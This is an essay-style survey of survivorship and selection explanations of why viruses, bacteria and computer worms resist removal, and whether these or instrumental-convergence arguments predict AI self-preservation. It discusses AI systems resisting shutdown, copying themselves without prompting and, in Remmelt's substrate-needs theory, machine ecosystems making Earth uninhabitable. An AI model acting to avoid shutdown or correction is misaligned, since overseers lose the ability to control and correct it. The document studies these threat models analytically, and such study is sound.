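# Survivorship explanations of persistence and defence traits in replicators, and what they imply for AI

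## Replicators, defence traits and the idea of a survivorship effect

Viruses, bacteria, genes and computer worms are hard to get rid of, partly because they have features that work against whatever would remove them. According to a survivorship explanation, observers see only variants with these features because those without them have disappeared. Biologists, philosophers and writers on AI disagree about how much this explains and whether it applies to AI systems, which developers train, test, release and withdraw.

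A person who recovers from influenza, for example, carries antibodies, proteins that fit a particular spot on the surface of the virus and stop it from entering cells. The virus makes many errors when it copies its genes, and a few of those errors change the shape of that spot. The old antibodies then fit badly, so the altered virus can infect people who were immune to the earlier form. It leaves more copies and after a few years becomes the most common form, which is why manufacturers have to keep changing the vaccine.

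Nothing in this process wants to survive. An influenza particle is eight strands of RNA in a coat of protein and fat, and no part of it represents the immune system or the future survival of influenza. Copying errors occur regardless of whether they help the virus, and most are useless or harmful. From the outside, the result still looks like evasion, and virologists call it that.

A replicator is anything that gets copied and passes its features on to the copies. Examples include genes, viruses and computer worms, which are programs that send copies of themselves from machine to machine. Biologists often treat genes as the replicators and the organism as a vehicle that carries them. The blogger bturtel applies the same distinction to AI in *Darwin's LLMs*, where the replicator would be a trait, or a pattern in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), rather than the whole model.

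A persistence trait is a feature that makes its bearer, or its bearer's copies, last longer or harder to remove. Defence traits are persistence traits that counter a particular threat. Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from late 2008, had both. It set itself to run whenever the machine restarted, and it blocked infected machines from reaching the websites of security companies. Somebody wrote that code on purpose, so the intention behind these traits was the programmer's, not the worm's.

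Here, wanting means having a represented goal that guides behaviour. Something inside the system stands for a state of affairs, and the system acts as it does because of how its actions would affect that state of affairs. This definition does not require feeling, and some quite elaborate machinery does not meet it. Freestone's forum post *There is only one goal or drive* describes a glowing bacterium that lives inside a Hawaiian squid. Each cell releases a little of a signalling substance and has a detector that responds only when the substance is concentrated, as it is when many cells crowd together in the squid's light organ. The detector then switches on the genes for light. The cell has an internal state that tracks crowding and guides its behaviour, but no state in it stands for the outcome of staying fed inside a squid, so by this definition the cell wants nothing.

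The idea of wanting to survive does not obviously apply to most living things, now or for most of evolutionary history, but popular writing often takes it for granted. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling an audience at Davos that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", with four billion years of evolution as his proof.

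### Instrumental convergence, a claim about agents

The best-known argument that AI systems will protect themselves does start from what the systems want. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, prevent changes to their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

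Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, explained the reasoning with a chess robot in a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal could be anything, and the system could run on neural networks or theorem provers. If someone turns off a robot whose goal is to play chess, it plays no more games. The robot therefore rates any action that lets this happen very low, and it will act to prevent it. This requires only the goal of playing chess and some foresight, not a fear of death or a separate wish to live.

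The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining some instrumental values, things worth having for the sake of something else, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. Self-preservation is one of them, but his argument for it applies only to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future, because only then does it help the agent to be around later.

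Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People do not have a drive to file tax returns, he observed, although filing them serves nearly everyone's goals. He added the qualification that a software agent able to make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any one body or installation, though it does have reason to preserve its goals. Copies of such an agent can survive the loss of one installation, much as copies of a gene can survive the death of an organism that carries it.

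The thesis does not claim that every agent must have an extra desire to survive. The wiki page *Instrumental convergence* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with plane passengers, who all have tickets because they want to go somewhere. It would be a mistake to infer from the tickets that they all enjoy buying them. People make the same mistake when they infer from a virus's hardiness that it has a will to live.

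Someone who accepts all of this can still ask why an AI system should have goals in the required sense. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises this worry before setting it aside. Most technology performs tasks for us without literally desiring anything, so it is unclear why smart technology should be different. If an AI system has no desires, Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to it.

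People cite viruses and worms as examples of self-protection without a goal. If they are right, proof that an AI system wants nothing would not by itself show that the system will be easy to remove. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that discussions of AI catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence, which he considers weak and speculative, when natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures and works as well in silicon as in carbon. Imperfect attempts at removal even help selection along, because the individuals that escape are the ones that reproduce. Boudry notes that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated one infectious disease, smallpox.

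Influenza is not strictly an instance of instrumental convergence, which concerns agents that have reasons, but a different process leads it to a similar result. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, also distinguishes the two, treating instrumental convergence as an argument that would hold even for AI systems that natural selection had never touched. Omohundro himself described one difference in his talk, saying that evolution acts only against weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, while a system that examines its own structure could deal with weaknesses nobody has yet found.

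### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary. The variations must be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large. And the variants must differ in how much they reproduce. These conditions don't require DNA, life or purpose. Influenza meets all three conditions. Its particles differ in the shape of their surface proteins, copies mostly keep the shape of the original, and particles with some shapes infect more people than others.

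The conditions are also easy to meet. The online forum version of *The Selfish Machine* treats them as the bare minimum for natural selection, with cases ranging from marginal to clear. Computer viruses are near the marginal end. The most infectious ones spread furthest, but they often do not mutate, and people design them. Selection therefore did not produce Conficker's blocking of security websites in the way that it produces influenza's changing surface, even if selection among worms helps to explain why Conficker became famous and a weaker worm did not.

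Selection can occur without inheritance. On a beach, soft stones wear down to sand and hard ones remain, so the average stone gets harder. This is selection by survival, a change in a collection caused only by some members lasting longer than others. The surf acts as a filter, which is any process that keeps some variants and removes others. Cumulative selection is repeated filtering in which the survivors are copied, so that new variation arises among copies of earlier survivors. Each winter's new influenza variants, for example, are slight alterations of forms that had already got past many immune systems, where antibodies act as the filter.

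### The planes that did not return and the fish that were not caught

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald, working at Columbia University, studied how to infer where bombers were vulnerable from the bullet holes in those that returned. In the usual version of the story, officers proposed putting armour where the holes were most concentrated, and Wald advised putting it where there were few.

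Suppose 200 bombers each take one hit, 100 in the engines and 100 in the fuselage. Engine hits bring down 60 planes and fuselage hits bring down 5, so 40 planes return with holes in the engines and 95 with holes in the fuselage. About 70% of the holes analysts see are in the fuselage, though both parts were hit equally often. The engines look safe because most of the planes hit there were lost. Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole group from only the members that survived.

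The same mistake occurs in finance. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* describes an investor who concludes from the American and British stock exchanges that shares have beaten bonds over the long run. Those exchanges have continuous records for over a century partly because their countries were lucky. Wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out exchanges elsewhere, along with their records.

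The fishing net example in the same book goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any much smaller ones. If the net cannot catch small fish, the catch is no evidence either way. Catching a hundred more with the same net would not help, because they would all be long whatever the pond contained.

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* treats the net as an ordinary selection effect and reserves the term "observation selection effect" for biases that exist because somebody has to be present to have the evidence. For example, we are bound to find that intelligent life arose on our own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. A wider sense that includes the net is more useful for replicators. In this sense, an observation selection effect is a pattern in the evidence that comes from which things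 an observer can see, not from the things themselves.

On the survivorship reading, persistence traits are common among the replicators we observe because variants without them are gone. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen explained in much the same way why the mouse runs from the cat. The reading is attractive because it doesn't require the virus to want anything. But "survivorship" is used both when a filter limits what we observe, as when a net misses small fish that are still in the pond, and when something is actually removed, as when gunners shoot down planes from a fleet. These two effects can be told apart and even compared in numbers.

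### Three claims that need separating

The thesis that replicators show self-protection without wanting can mean any of three things, and whether survivorship deflates or strengthens it depends on which is meant.

The possibility claim is that persistence traits can arise in things that want nothing. One sound case is enough to establish this, but the claim doesn't cover how often it happens.

The tendency claim is much bolder. It is that a newly made system of almost any kind will probably have persistence traits, even before any filter has acted on it. Omohundro's "present unless explicitly counteracted" is a claim of this sort, restricted to capable systems with goals. The thesis on GreaterWrong is also about what most goals would imply by default, with exceptions allowed. Even this restricted claim is contested. Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would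 be rational to pursue, which Bostrom's wording runs together. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failure.

He then supposes an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random, and asks which options it is more likely to choose than it would be by chance. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that open up more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival. His result is about agents that have desires, so it leaves open what to expect of systems that have none.

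The transfer claim holds that AI systems, as they are now made and used, will come to have persistence traits by being filtered. One could fully accept the possibility claim and still reject this one, as Boudry very nearly does. He argues that people decide, by testing and buying, which AI systems continue, and that they breed them for obedience much as farmers bred cattle. He expects selfish traits only if systems begin to reproduce in the wild without human supervision, though he thinks it plausible that some eventually will. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testing complex systems by their behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They grant that this copying is not yet a product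 of evolution, but think it opens the way to evolution that nobody controls.

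## The view that defences are only what is left after the rest vanished

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen compares two explanations of why a mouse runs from a cat. The older one, which he takes from St Augustine, is that the mouse runs because it perceives the cat as its enemy. This explanation relies on the mouse's perception matching the facts. Van Fraassen's Darwinist rejects the question: "Do not ask why the mouse runs from its enemy." The Darwinist's reason is that species that could not cope with their enemies no longer exist, so only species that can cope remain.

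Van Fraassen was writing about why scientific theories predict so well. A common answer is that the theories are at least approximately true, since otherwise their success would be a miracle. He replied that theories compete fiercely and the unsuccessful ones are abandoned, so nobody should be surprised that current theories succeed. The passage is short and he made little further use of it, but philosophers have argued about it for more than forty years.

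The reasoning suits influenza even better than it suits mice. A mouse probably does perceive the cat, whereas a virus has nothing to perceive with. It also helps to speak of variants instead of species, because natural selection acts mainly on individuals. Cats ate the mice that were slow to run, and those mice left fewer young. With that change, the argument goes like this:

1. New variants of a replicator arise without regard to whether they will last.
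2. Variants that lack a defence disappear, or become too rare to notice, much sooner than variants that have one.
3. Observers meet only the variants that remain.
4. Observers would therefore find defences common even if very few of the variants that arose had them.
5. So the commonness of defences among survivors does not show that replicators as such have any pull towards defence.

For influenza the premises are hard to dispute, and the conclusion is modest. Replicators might still have such a pull, but much the same ones would survive with or without it. The argument fits computer worms less well, because programmers put defences into worms on purpose, so it is not true that new worms arise without regard to persistence.

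### From survivors back to new variants

Suppose a million new variants of a virus arise, and only 100 of them have a feature that hides them from the immune system. Half of the hidden variants are still circulating a year later, compared with one in 100,000 of the others. That leaves 50 hidden variants and about 10 exposed ones. A virologist who samples the survivors finds that about 83% are hidden, although only 0.01% of the original variants were.

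Now suppose that half of the million had the feature from the start. The virologist finds 250,000 hidden survivors and 5 exposed ones. The share of hidden variants among newcomers is 5,000 times larger than before, but their share among survivors has only risen from 83% to nearly 100%. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would have trouble telling these two histories apart.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of variants with the defence for each one without it:

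odds among survivors = odds among new variants × (survival rate with the defence ÷ survival rate without it)

In the example, the survival rates differ by a factor of 50,000. To work back from survivors to newcomers, one has to divide by that factor, which can't be learned from the survivors alone and requires a count of the variants that failed. Extinction figures can't replace that count. *Adaptation* (Lewontin, 1978) estimates that at least 99.9% of all species have died out, but many of them had working defences for a very long time first.

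Copying makes the survivors even less informative about how often defences arise. Suppose a variant with a defence leaves 10% more copies in each generation than its rival, and the rival never dies out. After 200 generations, the ratio of the variant to its rival has grown by a factor of about 190 million (1.1^200). A variant that began as one in a million now outnumbers its rival by about 190 to one. Its abundance mostly reflects the 10% advantage and the 200 generations, so it is very weak evidence of how often such variants arise.

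This is an ordinary point about evidence in the philosophy of science. *The Sap Also Rises* (Earman, 1987) illustrates it with a case from cosmology. In the 1930s the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that two enormous numbers, one involving the age of the universe and the other the strength of gravity, are nearly equal. He proposed that gravity changes over time in a way that keeps them nearly equal. Robert Dicke replied that even if gravity stays constant, the numbers match during the only part of cosmic history when observers can exist. Observers would therefore find the match whether Dirac or the standard big bang theory was right, so finding it favours neither.

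Earman adds that the existence of observers is evidence if the competing theories differ in how likely they make it that observers exist at all. For replicators, the chance that any defended variant arises matters in the same way. Let p be the chance that a new variant has a defence and n the number of variants that arise. The chance of getting at least one defended variant is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and n is a billion, about a thousand defended variants should appear, so at least one is practically certain. If n is only a thousand, the chance of getting at least one is about one in a thousand.

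How much we can learn from a hardy survivor therefore depends on how many attempts there were. If people had made only a handful of some kind of thing and one proved very hard to remove, that would be good evidence that defences are common among new things of that kind. Viruses, by contrast, copy themselves in vast numbers and with many errors, so we should expect to find a hardy one even if defences almost never arise in any single copy.

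This weakens one argument for the tendency claim, which is a claim about p. The viruses people have to deal with are compatible with almost any value of p above zero, so they are poor evidence about a new system that no filter has yet acted on.

Omohundro's chess robot also supports the tendency claim, and this argument does not affect it. His case rests on the robot's goal and involves no population of failed robots. But anyone who cites both the chess robot and the influenza virus in support of the claim has only one argument for it.

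### The charge of tautology

Some critics say that survivorship explanations are empty, because "survivors have what it takes to survive" is true by definition. Darwinism has long faced the same charge. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and if the fittest are defined as the organisms that leave the most offspring, the phrase reduces to what the philosophers Pence and Ramsey call "the survival of those that survive".

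Biologists are partly responsible for this charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". In 1988 the philosopher Alan Musgrave applied the charge to van Fraassen's mouse, objecting that nobody explains why the mouse is biologically successful by saying that an unsuccessful mouse would have been eliminated.

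If the charge of tautology were right, it would damage the deflationary argument as much as its opponents' arguments. The deflationary argument needs the premise that variants without a defence disappear sooner, which is a causal claim that a tautology could not support.

Similarly, things with persistence traits tend to last by definition, but it takes evidence to show that a particular trait is one. Virologists learned that a changed spot on influenza's surface is a persistence trait by testing whether antibodies against earlier strains still bind to the new one.

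The standard reply to the tautology charge came from Robert Brandon in 1978 and from Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. They proposed that fitness is a disposition, or propensity, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break. On their definition, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring there. An influenza particle with an ideal new surface may still land on a door handle and dry out. That particle was fit but left no descendants, so fitness differs from actual survival, and a difference in fitness can help explain a difference in numbers.

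Philosophers of biology widely accept this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One objection, made in *Fitness as a Function*, is that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves and at best points towards an explanation. That seems right, but pointing towards an explanation is still useful. Salt is soluble because water molecules pull its charged particles apart, and an influenza variant is fit because the antibodies in most people's blood no longer bind to it. The explanation lies in the shape of the viral protein and the state of the population's immunity, and "fitness" summarises what follows from them.

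The definition was also hard to get exactly right. Suppose one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but if their offspring breed in the same way, the steady type has four descendants after two years and the variable type has three, and the gap keeps widening. Variation in offspring numbers therefore usually, though not always, lowers an organism's fitness, and other features of the distribution can matter too. Brandon's final formula contains a term that biologists can fill in only after studying the particular case.

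In 2013 Pence and Ramsey offered a general definition of fitness. They consider every possible line of descent from an organism, weight each by its probability, and ask how fast the line grows over an unlimited number of generations. By this definition, an organism that always has exactly one offspring is fitter than one with an even chance of none or two. Both average one offspring, but the chance that the second organism's line has died out approaches certainty as the generations pass.

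This example also shows how a propensity, which covers all the lines that might have been, differs from a record of survivors. After ten generations, only about 14% of the lines that gamble on none or two are left, with about seven living members each on average, while every steady line has one. An observer who saw only living lines would conclude that gambling is about seven times better, although nearly all the gamblers' lines are heading for extinction.

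Luck also causes trouble in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two populations whose past numbers suggest that one is fitter by 7 to 3, but whose next generation comes out 5 to 5. Either the latest result was chance or the earlier estimate was wrong. Still earlier counts do not settle it, because chance may have produced those too. Settling it requires knowing something about how the organisms' features work in their environment, apart from how many offspring they have left. A virologist, for example, can check directly whether a protein evades antibodies. In the invented example of the million variants, 10 of the 60 survivors had no defence, and only a check of this kind would identify them.

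Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by accepting that the principle of natural selection is a necessary truth. Elliott Sober holds that it can be one and still have a place in causal explanations. The odds formula above shows how that might work. It is arithmetic and could not be false, but combined with measured survival rates, which supply the empirical content, it explains why hidden variants came to make up 83% of the survivors.

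### How much of the view remains

The propensity reply does not undermine the numbered argument, so survivors are still poor evidence about newcomers. The argument depends only on unequal chances of lasting, and the reply gives a respectable account of what those chances are.

Van Fraassen's instruction not to ask why the mouse runs is harder to defend. Once fitness depends on particular features in a particular environment, we can explain why the mouse runs by looking at its legs, its eyes, the cats around it and what it loses by running from harmless things. Biologists spend much of their time asking such questions.

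Earman's story about a driver called Harry helps to separate the two points. Harry's car skids on a wet road, jumps the guard rail and starts to fall towards rocks 100 feet below. He wakes up between clean sheets with no broken bones. In one sense he should not be surprised to observe that his body is intact, since otherwise he could not observe it. But he can still reasonably ask why it is intact, and the answer might be that a tree broke the fall. Similarly, the survivorship argument gives a virologist reason not to be amazed that the viruses in her freezer have defences, but it does not explain why those particular viruses have them. Park, in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, makes a related distinction between asking why we have successful theories and asking why a given theory is successful.

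It is fair to say that defences are "only what is left" if this means that we can't infer a general tendency in replicators from how common defences are. But the defences themselves are real, unlike the six-inch minimum size that fish in a pond seem to have when a coarse net lets the smaller ones through.

The defences are real and harmful. Some bacteria make an enzyme that cuts the penicillin molecule open, and the enzyme destroys the drug in a patient's body however the bacteria came to have it. A deflationist can agree with Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which groups resistant bacteria with pests, parasites and viruses as nuisances that evolution keeps making hardier.

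The rarity of defences among new variants is also not very reassuring. If one bacterium in a million resists a drug and an infection contains a billion bacteria, about a thousand are resistant before the patient takes the first pill, and the drug then kills their competitors.

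## The view that selection makes wanting unnecessary

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins called Darwin's survival of the fittest "a special case of a more general law of survival of the stable". Some things are common because they last a long time, like mountains, and others because they form easily, like raindrops. Stable molecules were outlasting unstable ones before life began. Copying allowed a form to persist even when each copy was short-lived. An influenza particle on a door handle falls apart within a few days, but infected cells keep making more particles like it. According to Dawkins, a replicator becomes common if its copies last and it makes them quickly and accurately.

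One can read this remark as deflationary, since nobody thinks a mountain wants to last. But it also supports the stronger conclusion that a thing can become very hard to remove without representing its own survival, if defences build up wherever fragile forms vanish and the rest get copied. Convergence on self-protection would then extend to genes, viruses and perhaps software, which arguments about rational agents do not cover.

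### A goal and a filter side by side

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that agents may want very different things, but staying in operation helps with most of them, so most capable agents will try to stay in operation. The selection argument has a similar structure. Lineages (lines of copies descended from one original) face very different hazards, but some traits help against most of those hazards, so most lineages that last a long time have such traits.

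Some soil bacteria, for example, form spores when food runs short, wrapping their DNA in a thick coat and shutting down almost completely. The spore can survive drought, alcohol and often boiling water. It also survives many antibiotics, because these work by disrupting growth and a spore is not growing.

Suppose that 100,000 lineages of bacteria face ten different hazards in turn, and that 10,000 of the lineages can form spores. Each hazard wipes out half of the ordinary lineages but only a fifth of the spore-formers. After all ten, about 88 ordinary lineages and 1,074 spore-formers remain, so the spore-formers' share has risen from 10% to 92%. If the 10,000 instead had an enzyme that gave the same protection against only one of the hazards, about 16 of them would survive, and their share would rise only to 15%. Breadth matters in the same way for agents, because we can expect an agent with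 an unknown goal to use a particular means only if that means helps with many goals.

| | Argument from goals | Argument from a filter |
|---|---|---|
| What differs from case to case | Final goals, such as playing chess or making paperclips | Hazards, such as antibodies or drought |
| Why the trait is widely useful | It helps with most goals | It helps against most hazards |
| What ranks the options | Something inside the agent that stands for its goal | The pattern of which variants disappear |
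| When the ranking happens | Before the agent acts | After the variants have met the hazard |
| Where to expect the trait | In most capable agents, including the first one | In most lineages that have lasted a long time |

In the second column, the pattern of loss plays the part of the goal. The chess robot compares its options by how well they serve chess. Bacteria make no such comparison; copying errors produce variants, hazards destroy more of some variants than of others, and the next generation descends from the survivors. The result looks like a choice, but the process is very wasteful because cells must die to eliminate bad variants, whereas the robot can reject a bad plan without trying it. On its first day of operation, the robot could also work out the value of staying switched on, while selection needs many variants and time to act on them.

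The selection argument does have one advantage. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026), like Gallow, separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue, because agents care about several things at once. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he values fairness and other people's welfare as well as money. Selection among bacteria doesn't depend on what they value. If a trait leaves its bearers with more surviving copies after all its drawbacks, the filter makes it more common, so removal supplies the link between benefit and behaviour that Thorstad questions. The drawbacks can still outweigh the benefit. A spore can't grow or divide, so a lineage that forms spores too readily will lose ground to one that keeps growing.

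Even the argument from goals sometimes relies on selection. Its formal versions usually assume that an agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the best average result by its own standards. One defence of this assumption is that agents who choose in other ways expose themselves to sure losses, so any process that rewards good performance will weed them out. Tarsney (2025) mentions this defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but doubts that it works.

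### Survival as the only goal

Freestone thinks the usual argument about AI reverses ends and means. In that argument, the system's task, such as managing a schedule, is the end and survival is a means. Freestone puts survival first because whatever fails to keep itself going disappears, so other "goals" exist only to the extent that they help the things that pursue them to last. People will delete or replace an AI system that doesn't preserve itself, and it will then be unable to manage the schedule.

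He regards all goals as illusory to some degree, but holds that if anything in nature counts as a goal, it is self-perpetuation. He doesn't mean that organisms have survival in mind. He anticipates the obvious objection: "Sure, this is tautological. But you gotta admit it's hard to deny."

The only part of this view that is hard to deny is that things better at lasting tend to last. It does not follow that an AI system must put survival ahead of its task, because the system only has to exist for as long as the task takes. A match can light a candle even though it burns out within seconds. Even where a system must survive to do its task, survival need not be its aim, just as breathing is necessary for playing chess but is not the aim of it.

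Some of Freestone's own examples count against calling self-perpetuation the only goal, although selection allows for them because it has no foresight. Predators can eat so much of their prey that their own numbers crash, and a new strain of parasite can kill its hosts so fast that it dies out with them. Freestone also imagines a powerful AI system that destroys humanity while making paperclips and then stops because nobody is left to run the power plants. Such a system would be dangerous without being good at self-preservation.

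A more useful idea in Freestone's essay is that people are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks AI systems perform have no connection with the systems' own survival and reproduction. The danger would then come from the link between what a system does and whether it continues, which can exist even if the system has no goal.

### Selection among the parts of a machine

A more detailed argument of this kind concerns machines that maintain themselves. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, the AI safety writer Remmelt claims that instrumental convergence has a "hidden complement" called substrate-needs convergence. Instrumental convergence comes from optimisation inside a system, as its code works towards explicit goals, while substrate-needs convergence comes from outside, through selection on the system's parts according to what those parts need to exist.

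The argument starts with a general AI system that keeps itself in working order. Its hardware wears out, so it must produce replacements, and that takes mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Its code changes as it learns. The system is therefore a changing population of parts. Some parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or get copied, and those parts become more common whatever goals the system began with.

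Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body does, and manufacturing it requires conditions the body doesn't need. Remmelt concludes that selection would gradually push the environment towards what machines need, until humans could no longer live in it, and cites an estimate that this would take less than 500 years.

On Remmelt's account, error correction would not prevent this, because it removes only the harmful variants it can detect and the others spread. Remmelt's comparison is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that reproduces in cats and redirects the behaviour of rats, though it is far simpler than they are. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cat urine, cats eat them, and the parasite reaches its next host.

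The theory adds to the argument from goals because it would apply even to a system whose designers had given it exactly the right goals. *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up post by a writer sympathetic to the theory, describes growth as "an implied attractor state" that eventually overrides conflicting initial goals. But *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, restricts the theory to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient. No present AI system mines its own metals or makes its own chips, so the theory does not support the transfer claim about AI systems as people now make and use them.

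A commenter on Remmelt's post objected that deliberate planning works much faster than selection. A capable system could run many copies of itself that check one another's software and switch off any copy with errors. If these checks remove all variation, selection has nothing to act on. The objection is strong for plain copying, where a computer can detect errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. A random change to the file has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of leaving a 256-bit checksum unchanged.

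Remmelt replied that methods for catching flipped bits do not extend to software viruses, the mistakes of neural networks or interactions among many automated factories. Engineers designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera does not clean or heal itself. Remmelt's point about error correction is fair for changes that a system makes by learning, since no checksum can tell whether a change was a good idea. It does not establish that the uncontrolled effects would add up to human extinction. In the discussion of an earlier post, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a critic argues that intelligence should make control easier, and the reply is that the critic is disputing whether control failures are large enough to start accumulating. The general possibility of selection can't settle that question.

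### One criterion and many hazards

Instrumental convergence is surprising because different ends lead to the same means. According to this objection, the selection argument doesn't show this, because every lineage is selected for the same thing, which is lasting. It is therefore no more surprising that the survivors have traits for lasting than that marathon winners run fast.

The objection is correct about ends, but hazards and ways of life still vary. Plants have seeds, some bacteria have spores, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out and revive years later when water returns. These lineages separately evolved the same solution of shutting down and waiting, an example of convergent evolution. The definition of survival doesn't guarantee this convergence. If every hazard had required its own special defence, like the enzyme in the invented example, long-lasting lineages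 would have little in common.

The selection argument therefore supports a different thesis from Bostrom's. It applies to more kinds of thing because it does not require goals, but it predicts convergence only where selection favours things that survive hazards. Boudry's comparison of AI systems with cattle describes selection for obedience instead.

### Defences fitted to past hazards

Smallpox is the clearest example of Omohundro's point that evolution does not prepare for attacks that have yet to happen. The virus had elaborate defences against the human immune system. One of its proteins disabled complement, a group of blood proteins that attack invading microbes, and did so much more effectively in humans than the matching protein of the related virus used in the vaccine. Others bound the warning signals that infected cells send to their neighbours.

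In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign to eradicate smallpox. Teams searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus's defences did not protect it from this kind of search, because it had no animal host and nearly every patient had a recognisable rash.

A planning agent in the same position could have learned of the campaign and prepared for it, for example by finding a second host or causing infections without a rash. So the two arguments predict different kinds of self-protection. Selection should produce things that are robust against familiar threats and often helpless against new ones. Only the argument from goals could support the conclusion that an AI system would foresee and block attempts to switch it off, so that conclusion can't be inferred from the hardiness of viruses.

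Defenders of the selection argument can reply that selection continues after an eradication campaign begins. In 1955 the World Health Organization set out to eradicate malaria, relying mainly on the insecticide DDT and on drugs such as chloroquine. Mosquitoes resistant to DDT and parasites resistant to chloroquine spread, though neither had any foresight. Partly because of this resistance, the organisation gave up on near-term worldwide eradication in 1969.

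Lack of foresight matters less the faster useful variants appear relative to the hazard. The smallpox virus copied its DNA fairly accurately, and the vaccine prepared the immune system to recognise many parts of the virus at once, so no single change would have let it escape. Influenza can escape many people's antibodies with a few changes to one protein. The foresight objection therefore weakens the comparison between replicators and planning agents, but it offers little reassurance about replicators that vary quickly.

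### Lasting without a fight

Many things persist because there is little pressure to remove them. About 8% of human DNA comes from viruses that inserted their genes into our ancestors' cells. Most of these sequences no longer work, and they have lasted largely because they do little harm. Other things last because they are useful. Wheat grows on every inhabited continent because farmers sow it.

The glowing bacteria in the Hawaiian squid are a similar case to the wheat. On a clear night, a predator swimming below would see the squid as a dark shape against the starlit surface. The bacteria's light hides that shape, and in return the squid feeds them sugar. Freestone contrasts this arrangement with parasitism, which is easier but riskier because hosts punish the parasites they find. He argues that a partner that provides a real benefit is safer, but that the benefit is hard to fake.

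Usefulness is a persistence trait, because it makes copies last longer, but it is not a defence trait. This is a serious objection to any selection argument that moves from "it has lasted" to "it resists removal". The argument strictly implies only that long-lasting lineages have something that keeps them going. A defence becomes likely when a lineage is under attack and the defence harms the lineage less than the attack does. For example, penicillin-destroying enzymes spread among bacteria where people use penicillin.

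A defender can answer that usefulness, like defence, sometimes makes a replicator hard to remove. Wheat has no defence against a farmer who decides to plant something else, but billions of people now depend on it, so humanity could not give it up without a famine. That difficulty comes from what people would lose, however, and they could overcome it by finding a substitute. Resistant bacteria would still have to be killed even after people found a substitute for penicillin.

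### Disputes over the argument from goals

The argument from goals would be the better guide to AI systems that plan if it were secure, but philosophers dispute it too. Gallow's finding that random desires produce no general bias towards survival depends on precise assumptions. He represents an agent's desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that satisfy the agent more. Before learning the numbers, we expect the same value for every outcome, think a number equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that value, and treat the numbers as independent. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value. Gallow counts an option as convergent if the agent's chance of choosing it from n options is greater than 1/n, which is a low bar.

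He proves that for any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If its only choice, now or later, is whether to accept or avoid shutdown, it is equally likely to prefer either.

Biases appear when there are more options or later choices. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between A and B, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose A. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a third, A with altered desires. If all three values come from the same distribution, one of the first two will be the best in two cases out of three, so the agent will usually keep its desires. The bias towards having more choices works similarly. An agent that can take only one of five prizes, offered one a day, will pass up the first prize in four cases out of five, because that is the chance that a later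 prize is better.

Random desires can favour risking death, even though a dead agent makes no choices. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Pulling the trigger leads to more later choices, so, other things being equal, random desires favour it. Gallow has not shown that AI systems will be careless about survival, and he assumes only for the sake of argument that their desires would be random.

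Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually increases power in this sense, because a dead agent can't bring anything about.

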